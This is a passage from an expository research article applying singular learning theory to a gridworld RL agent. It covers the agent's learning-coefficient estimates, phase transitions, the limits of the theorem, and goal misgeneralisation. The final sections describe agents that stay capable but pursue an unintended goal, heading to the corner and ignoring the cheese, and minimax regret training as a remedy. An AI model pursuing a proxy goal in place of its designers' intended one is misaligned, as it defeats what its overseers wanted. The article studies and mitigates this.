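Elliott and colleagues tested one version of this concern, that the LLC is just a linear function of regret. If it were, it would change by the same amount per unit of regret at both transitions. Across the 23 runs with all three policies, the two rates differed by more than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.0001). This rules out an exactly linear relationship, but the ceiling could still affect the estimates.

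A better check would compare policies with equal regret. When the cheese is in the corner, the corner policy and the cheese policy both take a shortest path to it and have zero regret. An earlier version of the paper listed as a main finding that the LLC still differed between the two policies on these episodes. The November 2026 version leaves this out of the abstract and puts the results in an appendix. The second transition often appears in these results as a spike or a change of slope, but the estimates vary much more within and between runs. The result is suggestive, and is the most direct evidence that the LLC can detect something the regret does not show.

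### Can the formula predict the transitions?

The order of the policies fits the theory, but their timing does not. The regrets and mean LLCs in the table give a δλ/δG of about 700 for the first transition and 540 for the second. The second ratio is smaller, so the posterior should skip the corner policy and jump from random movement to the cheese policy after about 5,000 episodes. In training, nearly every run adopted the corner policy, after roughly 990 updates of at least 9,600 episodes each, or over 9 million episodes.

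Elliott and colleagues claim only that n is related to the number of training episodes, not that the two are equal. Giving each episode much less weight would shrink the difference in timing, but it would not bring back the corner policy, because the order of the two ratios would stay the same. The corner policy might still have a place in the sequence, because its estimated LLC of 126 varies widely between runs and a true value below about 110 would be enough. In their linearity test, which used measured returns, complexity also appears to rise more per unit of regret at the first transition, as it does in the calculation.

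The predicted effects of the settings are also hard to match to the fitted waits. With α = 0.5, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 reduces the regret gap at the first transition only from about 0.13 to 0.12, so n* should hardly change, but the fitted wait grows from about 670 updates to 1,670. With γ = 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 widens the gap, which should make the transition come earlier, but the fitted wait gets about 16% longer.

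A likely reason is that the mouse first learns to stop pushing into the walls. On its own, this mainly helps when the cheese is in the corner, and it helps less when γ is close to 1 because delay then barely reduces the return. The cheese's position and γ would therefore both change the wait in the observed direction. This explanation depends on the sequence of small improvements available to gradient training, which a comparison of finished policies leaves out.

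The theory accounts better for skipped stages. Raising α or γ makes the first improvement smaller relative to the second, and these were the changes that made networks skip the corner policy in the experiments.

### Where the theorem stops

The main theorem describes the posterior as n grows, under conditions that a real training run may not meet. The simplest condition is that no episode can earn more, even by luck, than the best expected return from its starting state. The gridworld meets this condition because each move has a fixed result, but a game with random rewards generally would not.

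The theorem also concerns local minima of the regret, where no small change to the parameters helps. The corner policy isn't a local minimum, because a slightly higher chance of moving right raises the return when the cheese is directly to the mouse's right. Training improves this policy slowly because it almost never tries that move, as in the earlier examples of rare success. Saddle points can also produce a staircase without any preference for simplicity.

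For policies that are not optimal, the proof also requires that any small change to the policy that leaves its true regret unchanged also leaves the regret estimated from episodes unchanged. The corner policy appears to fail this condition too. When the cheese is below the mouse, the mouse can go up or left in any proportion and earn nothing. All these policies have the same true regret, but their estimates from a finite set of episodes differ by chance. Multiplied by n, these differences grow like √n, which is faster than the complexity term λ log n, so noise could matter more than complexity. Elliott and colleagues also consider a posterior that uses the exact regret, which avoids this problem, but a learner would not know the exact regret from a finite number of episodes.

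Finally, the proof requires the network's output to be a real analytic function of its parameters, which is a strict form of smoothness. The mouse's network uses ReLU units, which have a sharp corner at zero, so the theorem does not formally cover it, though this may matter little in practice.

The larger gap is between Bayesian learning and gradient training. Bayesian learning compares every region of parameter space at once, while gradient training follows only one path through it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the theory of these transitions as mature for Bayesian learning and the results for gradient training as empirical. It cites a small supervised model in which error fell as the LLC rose, both when researchers updated a posterior with more data and when they trained by gradient descent. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians,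 Levine (2026) treats which solution training selects as a question that needs new mathematics.

Some researchers use the theory with weaker assumptions. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a separate small Bayesian model. The LLC can then describe how sensitive the network is at that checkpoint, even if no posterior governs how training gets from one checkpoint to the next.

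An experiment could separate the two kinds of learning by starting from a network that already goes straight to the cheese. The Bayesian theory predicts that, for small n, a learner will switch from this policy to a simpler one, because the posterior does not depend on the starting point. Gradient training on the same task should not move the network away from a policy with zero regret. If noisy training did return the network to the corner policy, and more readily when the cheese policy had a higher LLC, that would be much stronger evidence for a preference for simplicity than the order of the stages alone.

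### When training stops at the corner

The gridworld comes from research on *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

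Later work found less clear-cut behaviour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network trained with the cheese somewhere in a region near the corner. In new mazes, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, the network sometimes took one and sometimes the other, so the researchers looked for features of the maze that predicted its choice. A single network can therefore show parts of both policies, which the division into phases may hide.

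Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built the maze environment that Elliott and colleagues simplified. They proved that if the revealing situations, such as cheese away from the corner, are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can come within any given tolerance of the best average return. Their theorem does not establish whether training will find such a policy. Singular learning theory gives a reason it might, which is that the wrong goal can be simpler to represent.

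Under the free energy formula, making the revealing episodes rarer could greatly increase the data required. Moving from the corner policy to the cheese policy raises the estimated LLC by about 200, and the gain in return is proportional to α. Reducing α from 0.6 to 0.006 makes the revealing episodes 100 times rarer and raises n* for this step from about 4,600 to about 730,000, a factor of about 160. The timing predictions failed, so these numbers should not be taken literally, but rare episodes also slow gradient training because they contribute little to each update.

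Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose *minimax regret* training, in which a second program searches for the situations where the agent's regret is highest and trains the agent on those, instead of sampling situations at a fixed rate. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. The researchers proved that a policy close to optimal under minimax regret cannot misgeneralise within the situations available to the program. In experiments, agents trained with current versions of the method misgeneralised less often than agents trained the ordinary way, though the method did not always find a near-optimal policy.
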